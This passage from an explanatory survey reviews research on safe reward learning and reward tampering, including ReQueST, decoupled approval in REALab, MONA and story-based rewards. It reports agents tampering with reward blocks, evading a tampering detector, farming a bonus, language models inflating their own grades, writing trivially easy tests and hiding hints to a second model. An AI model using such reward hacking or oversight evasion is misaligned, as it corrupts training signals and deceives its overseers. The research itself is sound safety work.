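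In the digit task, the baselines' queries covered only the digits 5 to 9 and the test used 0 to 4, but the network that generated ReQueST's imagined digits had been trained on all ten. Of the three tasks, only the racing game used a learned model of the effects of actions, and its starting situations were the same in training and testing.

A house robot that acts at random may never open the cellar door. Its environment model would then have no recordings of the stairs and might predict a flat floor behind the door. The supervisor would label a step through the door as neutral, which fits the predicted scene but is wrong for the real stairs. Searching for novel scenes doesn't solve this, because the search can only use scenes that the model can generate. The four networks don't reveal the error either, because they disagree about rewards and not about where the door leads. The realism term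 makes the search less likely to produce queries about the cellar at all. But weakening that term risks sequences that nobody can interpret, which is what the search produced in the racing game when it could choose the scenes as well as the actions.

Random behaviour can also be dangerous, as the robot may fall down the stairs while collecting recordings. Reddy and colleagues reply that one environment model can serve many later tasks, so the agent takes this risk only once. They also suggest training the model on safe demonstrations by experts and on records of past failures.

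Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a gap in the recordings does to the guarantee. Their agent can't act in the real environment. It has a fixed set of recordings, from which it learns an environment model, and it asks people which of two imagined runs they prefer. With high probability, its shortfall from the best policy is at most

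a · C / √(recorded steps) + b / √(comparisons),

where a and b vary only slowly with the amounts of data. C measures how poorly the recordings cover the situations that the best policy would lead to. More comparisons reduce only the second term. If the recordings miss something that the best policy needs, C can be infinite, and then the bound guarantees nothing however many questions people answer.

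Even a finite gap makes questions less useful. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε is the shortfall we will accept and ε_T is the part due to the recordings. If we accept a shortfall of 20 points out of 100, raising ε_T from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of comparisons.

To handle gaps, Pace and colleagues train several environment models on the recordings and make the agent avoid places where the models disagree. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, the agent needed about 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best policy. A method that requested comparisons of recorded runs needed 642, and one that could act in the real environment needed 75. A robot trained this way would probably stay out of the cellar if its models disagreed about what was behind the door. But it would never learn whether there was anything useful there, and its models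 could all make the same mistake, as the watering agent's 500 networks did.

### Human labellers in a three-dimensional world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tests ReQueST with people and a more complicated environment. The agent sees a simulated arena in first person and should eat three apples, one of which is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge is unsafe.

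In the other version, the agent can break the reward channel. The distance between two red blocks in the arena sets the reward that the environment reports, so if the agent pushes one of them, every later reward in that episode is wrong. As with the robot's wet sensor, the reported reward can be high for reasons unrelated to apples.

Rahtz and colleagues replaced random behaviour with human exploration. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total steering the agent, with instructions to explore thoroughly and stay safe, and produced about 15,000 recordings. The environment model learned from these recordings. Another ten hours of human work went into *reward sketches*, in which a contractor watches a short imagined clip and draws a curve that shows how well the agent is doing at each moment. The curve rises as the agent approaches an apple and drops to its minimum near an edge or a red block.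 The contractor sketched 500 clips of random actions, then 200 that the search had chosen for high or low predicted reward.

In the arena without walls, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with a standard algorithm. All of the falls with ReQueST were contractors' mistakes during the recordings. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. The standard agent learned from the true rewards and ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge. A random agent ate one apple and fell in about half of its episodes.

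In the arena with the blocks, the standard agent hardly learned the task. Instead, it pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which gave it a high reward. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, although it sometimes touched the blocks in the smaller arenas. Its reward came from sketches that people drew outside the arena, so moving the blocks could not raise it. This is the clearest experimental case here of feedback from elsewhere protecting an agent from a corrupt reward signal.

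Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained everything again and collected new sketches, and the agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had marked down every scene near the edge, so the agent kept its distance even though the environment model had been trained without any recordings of falls. This works only if a danger has a margin around it. They give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there is almost nothing between holding the cup and having dropped it. They suggest letting the robot drop plastic cups in training and hoping that the model generalises.

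Limited coverage caused other problems. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, and an agent trained on simple good, unsafe and neutral labels barely managed to eat one. Training on the sketches worked better because they also carried information about the approach to the apple. When the red blocks were out of view at the start of an episode, the environment model generated blocks in arbitrary places, so Rahtz and colleagues let the agent start only where it was likely to see them.

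They also found it hard to tell in advance whether the coverage was good enough. To check the recordings, they used the game engine's true rewards, which would not be available in a real house. They held back some sketches to test the reward model, but its error on them did not reliably predict how well the agent did, partly because the agent reached scenes unlike those the contractor had sketched. In the end, they chose the reward model's settings by running the agent in the actual environment, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world application.

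One of the failures came from a rule that no person had judged. The sketches reward being close to an apple, so the best policy would be to stand next to one forever. To prevent this, Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100 each time the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and then quickly fell, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes learned to collect the bonus repeatedly without eating anything, by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and looking back.

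The method also assumes that people can recognise an unsafe scene. This is reasonable for cliffs, but Rahtz and colleagues expect that future systems may tamper in ways that people can't recognise. Sketches would then have the same gaps as feedback from evaluators who read only the log.

### A person inside the simulator

Robotics researchers now train in learned simulators for similar reasons. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies inside a video model, with separate estimates of success and safety cost, so that collisions happen only in simulation. The closest successor to ReQueST that uses human judgements is DROPJ, which Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They object that ReQueST keeps the user waiting while a slow search composes each round of questions. DROPJ instead records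 a person driving the agent around the learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately entering unsafe places. It takes its questions from these recordings, so it needs no search.

The person then watches pairs of short clips. If only one clip is safe, it wins automatically, and if both are safe, the person picks the better one. The label depends on why the clip won. For example, a safe clip that beats an unsafe one gets a label of 1, and a clip that wins for another reason, such as driving faster, gets 0.75. In the standard model of preferences, a label of 0.75 fits best when the clips' total rewards differ by about 1.1. No finite difference fits a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart. When both clips are unsafe, the label is 0.5, and the model doesn't learn which is worse. A version with several reasons can treat hitting another car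 as worse than hitting a pothole, and hitting a pothole as worse than driving on grass.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present as a theorem the claim that reward models trained this way prioritise safety. Their proof shows that safety labels have a stronger effect on a reward model that is still uncertain. This is a good reason to expect safer behaviour, but it sets no limit on how often the agent will crash.

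In experiments with real users and two racing games, letting a person generate the clips greatly reduced computing time, and preferences led to better driving than other kinds of feedback. Including safety reasons in the feedback made the agent safer or made it favour the kind of safety the user had ranked highest, but the agent sometimes drove worse or became less safe in another way.

In a simulator, a person who knows what a cliff is can steer towards one that an automatic search might never propose. But the simulator is trained on earlier recordings, and if these contain no cliff, it may not produce one. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore ask for recordings that include past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle gently hitting a foam barrier.

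## Experiments with a supervisor who judges actions the agent did not take

Rahtz and colleagues protected their agent's reward by having people judge clips outside the arena, which required a learned simulator and many hours of human work. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a method that needs no simulator. The agent learns in its ordinary environment, but the supervisor judges a different action from the one the agent takes.

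The supervisor gives *approval*, a score for how good an action is overall, including its later effects. So the agent only has to find the action with the highest approval in its current state. Training that ignores later scores is called *myopic*.

### Two draws from one policy

If the supervisor scores the action that the agent has just carried out, the score arrives after any damage the action did to the scoring system. The supervisor could instead score each action before the agent carries it out, but then the agent would have to wait at every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait. In each state, the agent

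1. draws an action from its policy and carries it out;
2. draws another action from the same policy, independently, and asks the supervisor about it;
3. receives a score for the action it asked about and makes that action more or less likely in future.

Suppose a robot can either do useful work, which earns an approval of 1, or press a button, which earns 0 but adds 5 to the next score.

| Action carried out | Action judged | Score received |
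| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Button | 0 |
| Button | Work | 6 |
| Button | Button | 5 |

In ordinary learning, the supervisor always judges the action the robot took, so the robot gets 1 for working and 5 for pressing the button, and it learns to press the button. When the judged action is drawn separately from the action taken, the robot is equally likely to have pressed the button whichever action the supervisor judges. If it presses the button half the time, the bonus of 5 for pressing it adds an average of 2.5 to both scores. Working then averages 3.5 and pressing the button 2.5, so working still scores 1 higher.

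The supervisor only has to rate useful work above pressing the button, and doesn't have to know that the button changes the scores. ReQueST, in contrast, depends on users recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it. Uesato and colleagues think the two approaches complement each other, since a supervisor who notices tampering can also mark it down.

### Why a fixed bonus cancels out

Uesato and colleagues prove that the method works for any error that adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the agent asks about:

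observed score = δ(s, k) + c_s′.

Here δ(s, k) is the true approval of action k in state s, and s′ is the state the agent reaches through the action it took. The error c_s′ can be any size and can differ between states, but can't depend on k.

Their main proof is for a policy gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy's settings directly. After each score, it changes the settings by

α × observed score × ∇ log π(k | s),

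where π(k | s) is the probability that the policy picks k, the gradient ∇ log π(k | s) points towards settings that make k more likely, and α controls the size of the change. Because the agent draws its two actions independently, the average effect of the error is the average error multiplied by the average gradient. The average gradient is always zero. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so they can't all increase, and the pushes towards the different actions cancel when we weight each one by how often the agent asks about it. The average change is therefore the same as it would be without any error.

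We can check this with the robot. Suppose a single setting θ controls how likely the robot is to work, and it now works half the time. If α is 1, a score for work raises θ by half the score, and a score for the button lowers θ by half the score. The four rows of the table are equally likely and change θ by 0.5, 0, 3 and −2.5, for an average of 0.25. The average would be the same if the button added nothing. Ordinary learning uses only the first and last rows, whose changes average −1, so it makes the robot press the button more.

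The result holds on average, but a single update can still go the wrong way, as the −2.5 does. A larger bonus makes the updates noisier, so the robot may need many more of them before the average effect is clear.

### A hidden link between the two draws

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning. If only the second draw is changed, the agent often learns to press the button, because the two draws are independent at any one moment but both depend on the policy, which changes during training.

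Suppose the robot presses the button 90% of the time in one period and 10% of the time in another of the same length. The average bonus is 4.5 in the first period and 0.5 in the second. Questions about the button have an average score of 4.1 because nine tenths of them fall in the first period. Questions about work have an average score of 1.9 because nine tenths of them fall in the second, even though work has the higher approval in both periods.

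Weighting each score in inverse proportion to the probability of asking that question at the time fixes the problem. Both periods then count equally for both actions, the average bonus is 2.5 for each, and work leads by 1 again. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the differences between the agent's estimates converge to the true differences in approval.

The experiment used a tiny world with approvals of 1 and 0 and a bonus of 10, with 100 runs from random starting estimates. The corrected agent favoured the useful action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs. This happened in 15% of runs without the correction, and it never happened when the supervisor judged the action that was carried out. The policy gradient version, which needs no correction, reached the same level in 95% of runs.

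They then generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions each, and made the errors larger than the rewards. The policy gradient agent with separate draws earned more than 80% of its approver's true reward in every world. Without separate draws, it did so in only 35%.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

For a harder test, the team used a three-dimensional simulation that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe in *REALab*. An ordinary simulator sends the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch. REALab instead stores each score as the distance between two blocks, as in the arena where Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block distorts only the next score, while moving the other distorts every later score in the episode.

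In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and eating it ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small apples first. A network that had learned the task from the true rewards stood in for the supervisor, and it was not designed to penalise tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampered with if the score the agent read ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The results are averages over two training runs per agent.

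| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
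| True rewards, which the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with true rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental. The decoupled policy gradient agent matched that figure.

Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from approval and myopic training, not from the separate draws. An agent that learned from approval of its own actions collected apples as intended until its route took it close to a block, which it then picked up and threw. It didn't go looking for blocks, because myopic training doesn't reward creating an opportunity to tamper later. The separate draws removed the incentive to tamper when an opportunity came up along the way.

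The detector in the second row shows why penalties alone can fail. This network, trained to recognise tampering, caught every held-out tampered episode by an ordinary agent. But an agent trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In a second task, the network that gave approval had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, and the separate draws made no clear difference.

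Kumar and colleagues treat REALab as a minimum test because it covers little of the real problem. An agent that fails it should worry us, but one that passes may still tamper elsewhere. Moving blocks mostly shifts scores by a constant, which is close to the kind of error the theorem allows. The agent can't, for example, permanently raise its scores for one particular action. The tampering rates also depend on where the designers put the blocks, because an agent that never came near them never discovered what they did.

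### Errors that depend on the question

The theorem fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the score only when the supervisor is judging that same action. For example, a personal assistant might send its user a message arguing that such messages are useful. The user would then rate the messages more highly but rate everything else as before.

Suppose the robot's button adds 5 only to scores for pressing the button. Work then always scores 1. Pressing the button scores 5 if the robot has actually just pressed it and 0 otherwise, so if the robot presses it with probability p, pressing scores 5p on average. Work has the higher average score only while p is below one in five. A robot that starts below that level will learn to press the button even less, but one that starts above it will learn to press it more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker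 guarantee holds when the probability of such actions stays small, but they leave the proof to future work.

A sensor that sticks at one value causes less trouble. If pressing the button makes the next score 5 whatever the robot asks about, work's lead shrinks from 1 to 1 − p, so the robot learns more slowly but still in the right direction. But if the sensor stays stuck, as in the flooded shower, the scores carry no information.

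The method also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate before anything distorts it. This is a demanding assumption, because the supervisor has to predict the consequences of actions the agent never took.

### Other actions in the same state

Under the original definition of decoupled feedback, a robot in the kitchen can learn the reward of any other state. Decoupled approval covers much less, because the robot only learns about other actions in its current state. In the hall, it can get a score for stepping through the cellar door without doing so, but it can't find out what to do in the cellar until it gets there. Uesato and colleagues point out that this has the advantage of focusing the supervisor's effort on the situations the agent encounters.

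The two methods also make different assumptions about errors. The majority vote allows any false report from a corrupt state, but at most q states can be corrupt. Decoupled approval allows errors in every state, but the error in a given state must be the same for every question. If the errors in the hall favour one action, the robot gets no reports from other rooms to correct them.

Asking about an action also doesn't prevent the robot from taking it. The robot draws the action it takes and the action it asks about from the same policy, so during training it steps through the cellar door about as often as it asks about doing so. Scoring each action in advance would let the supervisor stop the robot, but the robot would have to wait for each score, a delay that decoupled approval avoids.

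### Language models that grade themselves

Language models increasingly evaluate their own answers during training, which gives them direct control over a score. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, measured what happens when that score is also the reward. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each model trained under three conditions:

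- **Control.** The model answers, and an external measure of accuracy sets the reward.
- **Honest.** The model answers and then grades its answer, but the external measure still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade.** The model answers and grades its answer, and its grade is the reward.

A model that always gives itself the top grade of 1 earns more reward than one that grades honestly, unless its answers are perfect. On summaries, the Llama model in the Selfgrade condition soon earned a reward of about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, which used external rewards, both were about 0.20.

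The models overrated their summaries less when the grade did not affect the reward, but they still overrated them. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and by about 0.55 in the Honest condition. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining 0.55 to overconfidence that the model already had. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the Honest models hardly overrated themselves. These grades would therefore be least reliable as training evidence on the tasks where accuracy is hardest to check.

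A model can also learn the task while inflating its grades. In the Selfgrade condition, Mistral got about 75% of its arithmetic right. The study is small and allowed only the simplest kind of cheating. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

### An overseer's forecast in place of later outcomes

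*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses approval against a different problem, in which an early action sets up a false reward for a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to make such preparations because it gives the early action credit for later rewards. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) removes that credit and rewards each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned a reward if it passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. With MONA, its programs passed fewer of its own tests but did better on independent ones. The overseer has to forecast without using real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval of a loan summary on the decision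 that a second, frozen model made from it, the agent learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model used the hint. MONA also judges the action that the agent took, so it does not protect against an action that distorts its own score, the problem that separate draws address.

In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, the podcast host Daniel Filan also raised the case of an overseer who foresees a high reward but not how the agent will get it. Such an overseer might approve the preparations for a false reward. One who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve them, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it. Lindner agreed that Filan's case could happen, for example if the forecasts came from a prediction market, but thought it less likely than the other two.

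There is little evidence yet on how well MONA works with an imperfect overseer. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera to be rewarded for two. In the original project's data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA and an ideal overseer. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with simple models trained to predict good and bad behaviour, the agent in the best run also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath trained these agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so they may have learned too little to cheat.

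## Experiments that turn stories into rewards

An overseer can judge only some of an agent's work, but people have already written stories about a vast number of situations. Everitt and colleagues concluded that stories could give an agent evidence about almost any state. Their theorem assumes that each report contains a reward, but stories don't contain numerical rewards, so applying it requires a system that turns text into rewards. Riedl and Harrison's Quixote was an early attempt to build one.

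### Why stories might carry values

Riedl (2016) argues in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that nobody could write out a complete set of values for a domain as complex as the real world. But storytellers put their culture's values into their characters without trying to. If the characters in many stories pay before leaving a restaurant, a reader can infer that people are supposed to pay, even if no story states the rule.

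Stories also have advantages over demonstrations. Demonstrating a task usually requires performing it in the agent's own environment, but a storyteller doesn't need to know anything about that environment. People can tell stories without training, and stories can include a character's thoughts, which an observer can't see.

According to R&D World's *Reading Robots May Learn Society's Ways*, Riedl and Harrison wrote that an artificial intelligence that has adopted a culture's values "will strive to avoid psychotic-appearing behavior except under the most extreme circumstances". Their experiments tested a much narrower claim, with agents that each learned a single task.

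### From crowdsourced stories to a reward

The standard example for Quixote is a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. The fastest and cheapest way is to rob the pharmacy. A designer could add a penalty for robbery, but would have to think of every other bad shortcut, such as pushing to the front of the queue. In people's stories about this errand, the character usually waits in line and pays, so Quixote rewards the robot for doing the same.

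The full process has six steps:

1. **Collect stories.** Many people describe how one task usually goes, in simple sentences.
2. **Find the events.** An earlier system of Riedl's, called Scheherazade, groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards sentences that fit no group. It also learns which events come before others and which are alternatives. The result is a *plot graph*.
3. **Match events to actions.** The storytellers didn't know what the agent can do, so Quixote compares each event with a short description of each action.
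4. **Remove the rest.** Quixote deletes every event that matches no action.
5. **Build a tree.** In the *trajectory tree*, each path from the root to the end of a branch is one possible story.
6. **Assign rewards.** An action that moves the agent to the next event in the tree earns a positive reward, and any other action costs 1. The agent then learns by Q-learning.

For step 3, the system turns each sentence and each action description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of an event E and an action A is

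sim(E, A) = (1/n) × the sum of cos(e, A) over the n sentences e in the event,

where the cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the action counts as a match.

The tree can be much larger than the graph. Suppose the robot needs to get a prescription and cash, in either order, before it can buy the drugs. The graph has three events, but the tree has a separate branch for each order. With five errands that could come in any order, the tree would need 120 branches.

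The agent needs the tree to keep track of its place in the story. If every entry into the bank earned a reward, the agent could collect rewards forever by walking in and out, as the racing boat did by circling its lagoon. Quixote makes the agent's position in the tree part of its state, so once the agent has moved past "enter the bank", entering again brings a penalty of 1, like any other step. Tracking the position slows learning, because an agent with 100 situations and a tree of 827 events could face up to 82,700 combinations.

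### Results in the pharmacy

Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, tested the last two steps in a grid called Pharmacy World, which contains a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent should return home with strong drugs, which require a prescription, or with weak ones if it can't get strong ones. It can get a prescription by being examined at the clinic or the doctor's office, but each examination fails 25% of the time. It can also steal what it needs.

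The researchers wrote the 213 stories themselves, which gave a tree of 827 events, and matched events to actions by hand. Each event was worth 10 points times the proportion of stories that contained it. After 200,000 practice episodes, the agent was examined, withdrew money, bought the drugs and went home. If the first examination failed, it tried the other one, and if both failed, it bought the weak drugs. All these routes were among the acceptable stories.

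To judge whether this behaviour was humanlike, 83 participants watched pairs of recordings. One recording in each pair showed the Quixote agent. The other showed either a baseline agent, which earned a reward only for getting home with drugs, or an agent programmed to copy what at least two of three human players had done.

| Comparison | Examinations | Quixote more humanlike | Other more humanlike | Equal |
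| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline agent | First succeeds | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Baseline agent | First fails | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Baseline agent | Both fail | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| Copy of human players | First succeeds | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Copy of human players | First fails | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Copy of human players | Both fail | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Participants clearly preferred the Quixote agent to the baseline, but when an examination failed they usually preferred the copy of the human players. The human players kept trying to get a prescription before they did anything else, whereas the Quixote agent went to the bank between attempts because that was more efficient. Small differences in these counts mean little, because 12 of 33 responses rated either the Quixote agent or the copy as more humanlike when the first examination succeeded, even though the two behaved identically in that case.

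### One missing reward and the agent steals

In their most informative experiment, Harrison and colleagues removed one event at a time from the tree to imitate a system that fails to match an event to an action. The agent stole when they removed withdrawing money, buying strong drugs or buying weak drugs, but behaved acceptably in every other case.

Buying takes two actions, asking for the drugs and paying for them, while stealing takes one. If every action has a reward of −1, buying totals −2 and stealing totals −1, so the agent steals. If paying has a reward of 5 instead, buying totals 4 and the agent buys. Stealing still has the same reward as taking a step down the street, so the agent avoids it only as long as buying has a higher total.

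An extra match can do the same damage as a missing one. When the researchers matched events to actions automatically, "buy strong drugs" matched both purchasing the drugs and picking them up, which is theft if the agent hasn't asked for them. Suppose purchasing earns 9 and picking up earns 8.5 because it is a slightly worse match. Buying requires the extra step of asking, which lowers its total to 8, so the agent steals. If picking up earned 7.5, the agent would buy. Harrison and colleagues conclude that designers must tune the rewards precisely wherever an unacceptable alternative exists. That weakens the case for stories, because designers turned to them to avoid listing the unacceptable alternatives.

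### A typical bank robbery

In a second paper with the main title *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) tested the whole process on 60 short accounts of a bank robbery written by crowd workers. The accounts had two characters, John the robber and Sally the teller, and used simple sentences with one verb and no pronouns. After Scheherazade's cleaning step, they became about 350,000 plots, most of which differed only in the order of events. The simulated bank had 97 possible actions, and a single agent chose the actions of John, Sally and the police.

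Without stories, the agent found shortcuts that matched none of the plots. When it earned a reward for reaching any ending, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he took the money. When it earned a reward for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left without dealing with anybody.

With rewards from stories, the agent's robbery always followed one of the plots that remained after matching. Its quality depended on how well the system matched events to actions.

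| Matching method | Plots left | Events in the tree | Resulting robbery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | Not given | Not given | Follows a plot |
| Similarity above 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Follows a plot, but the police never appear |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much like the robbery with hand matching |
| Similarity above 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Follows a plot, but with odd behaviour |

With the matching threshold at 0.8, the system found no match for the police's actions, so it deleted the police from the stories. At 0.6, it accepted matches that made no sense. Showing Sally the gun counted as completing many different events, so John could progress through the story by repeatedly showing her the gun. This robbery still passed the test, because Harrison and Riedl counted any behaviour as consistent if the completed events formed a plot in the matched set. The test therefore can't detect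 errors in the matching.

Quixote rewards behaviour that is typical in the stories, whether or not that behaviour is decent. The crowd workers described how they thought a bank robbery would go, and the agent earned points when John threatened a teller with a gun. In the pharmacy, typical behaviour is also decent, but only because the storytellers described an ordinary errand.

### A comic strip with the labels built in

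A system learning what is acceptable also needs examples of unacceptable behavior. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) takes examples of both from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has appeared in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since 1940. In everyday situations, Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves badly, so each panel is already labeled as good or bad behavior.

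The team took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, because older strips reflect older manners. They replaced the characters' names with pronouns so that a model couldn't use the names as clues. They used half of the sentences for training and half for testing. Each model read a single sentence and classified the behaviour as *normative*, meaning in line with social expectations, or *non-normative*.

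| Classifier | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| XLNet, a language model, without training on the comic | 60.6% |
| BERT, another language model, without training on the comic | 61.4% |
| Neural network that reads the sentence in both directions | 68.7% |
| Neural network designed to detect positive or negative feeling | 75.4% |
| 20 human participants | 81.8% |
| BERT after training on the comic | 90.8% |

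The BERT model matched the comic's answers, which counted as correct, more often than people did. It had been trained on hundreds of those answers, while the participants relied on their own opinions, so its higher agreement doesn't make it a better judge of conduct.

Frazier and colleagues then tested the models on *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and on summaries of science fiction stories from fan websites. They report that the models performed adequately on both without further training and, after training on a few labelled examples, nearly as well as they had on the comic.

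This result is weaker evidence about hard cases because of how the researchers chose the test sentences. Five crowd workers labelled each sentence, and the researchers discarded those on which the workers disagreed too much. That removed 345 of 900 sentences from *Plotto* and 355 of 800 from the science fiction summaries, about four in ten overall. The workers also had to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, which again measures what is typical more directly than what is good.

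The team intended the classifier as a *prior*, a starting belief about which actions are acceptable, which an agent can combine with other evidence. They point out that an agent learning by imitation may do harm before it has learned enough, and that people find it hard to demonstrate not doing something. In 2021, members of the group trained agents in text-based worlds with two rewards, one for the task and one from the classifier. Suppose a robot earns 10 for bringing the medicine and loses 1 per action, and the classifier adds 3 for each acceptable action and subtracts 3 for each unacceptable one. Asking and then paying earns 10 − 2 + 6 = 14, and stealing earns 10 − 1 − 3 = 6.

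In this example theft has its own penalty, so the robot wouldn't start stealing just because a reward for paying was missing. The classifier also covers far more situations than a tree built for one errand, because it accepts any sentence. But it labels each sentence without the surrounding story. Breaking down a bedroom door is right if the house is on fire and wrong if someone inside is asleep, and a sentence that mentions only the door doesn't distinguish the two cases.

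### Making the world resemble a story

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of stories to one. Its agent plays text games, in which it reads a description of its surroundings and types short commands. In the game *9:05*, the agent wakes up at home and has to go to work. An ordinary agent leaves at once because that earns it points. A person who would like it to have breakfast and a shower first can tell it so in one sentence about a morning routine.

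The method represents both the story and the game as a *knowledge graph*, a set of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object. "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes ⟨you, drink, coffee⟩ and ⟨you, in, kitchen⟩. One language tool extracts these facts from the story before training. During the game, a second model answers questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?" after each move and adds the answers to a graph of the game world. The reward at each step is

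r′ = r + α × rˢ + β × rᵉ.

Here r is the game's own score, rˢ is a fixed amount for each new fact in the game graph that is also in the story graph, and rᵉ is a bonus for facts the agent has never seen. The constants α and β weight the two additions. If the story mentions a shower and breakfast, and each matching fact adds 1, an agent that does both before work earns 2 more than one that leaves immediately.

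The method rewards a fact only when it is new to the game graph, so drinking a second coffee should earn nothing. Quixote needed a tree to prevent this kind of repetition, and it also needed dozens of stories. Peng and colleagues deliberately left the order of events out of the story graph, because the agent can learn by trial and error which things have to come first. A story can also include things that don't exist in the game. ChatGPT's story for *9:05* included a cup of coffee that the game doesn't have, so the agent never earns that part of the reward.

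They compared agents with and without these rewards in three sets of experiments on everyday routines, a role-playing game with different personas, and stories that didn't fit the game. They report that the stories made the agents' role-play more humanlike and that the agents could adapt to different character preferences.

Ignoring the order of events does little harm when the story is about manners at breakfast. But in a pharmacy, an agent that took the medicine, went home and came back to pay would earn the same story reward as one that paid first. The story reward also doesn't penalize extra acts, so an agent that waited in line, paid and then robbed another customer would lose no reward. A single story can therefore encourage the acts it mentions, but it doesn't discourage any others.

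Nothing the agent does in the game can corrupt the story, but the reward also depends on the agent's current description of the world. If the second model's description wrongly includes a shower, the agent gets the reward for having had one. Similarly, a robot with a wet sensor could learn from stories that people should be clean and still be wrong about whether it was clean itself.

### What storytellers leave out

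Stories leave gaps because people don't tell each other what everybody knows. In Riedl's example, a news report about a bank robbery contains only what made that robbery different from others, so a system that read many such reports would learn very little about how banks work. Riedl calls stories worth telling outliers and suggests two ways to fill the gaps. Readers can infer from a story about an unexpected obstacle that things normally go smoothly, and researchers can ask people for typical stories at the level of detail they want, as they did for Quixote. Children's books also help, since many explain what to expect at the doctor's or on the first day of school.

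Collecting stories separately for each task works, but it gives up the broad coverage that made stories attractive. The pharmacy stories contain no evidence about how to behave in a library. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?* reported in 2016 that Quixote works best on jobs very similar to those in its stories, although the researchers hoped to extend it.

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that stories may not contain enough detail for behaviour such as driving. In Quixote, the agent fills in missing detail by working out the steps between events for itself. But it chooses the quickest steps, because each one carries a penalty of 1. If the story has John drive to the pharmacy, the agent earns its reward for arriving, and stopping at a red light on the way only delays it.

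Wu and Lin learn from records of human behaviour, assuming that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever their goals. Records of people walking or shopping therefore contain evidence about manners even if nobody in them is doing the agent's task. The agent receives a penalty for actions that it favours more than people do and that people almost never take, and a bonus for actions that people nearly always take but it tends to neglect. The penalty and bonus grow with the difference between the agent's behaviour and people's.

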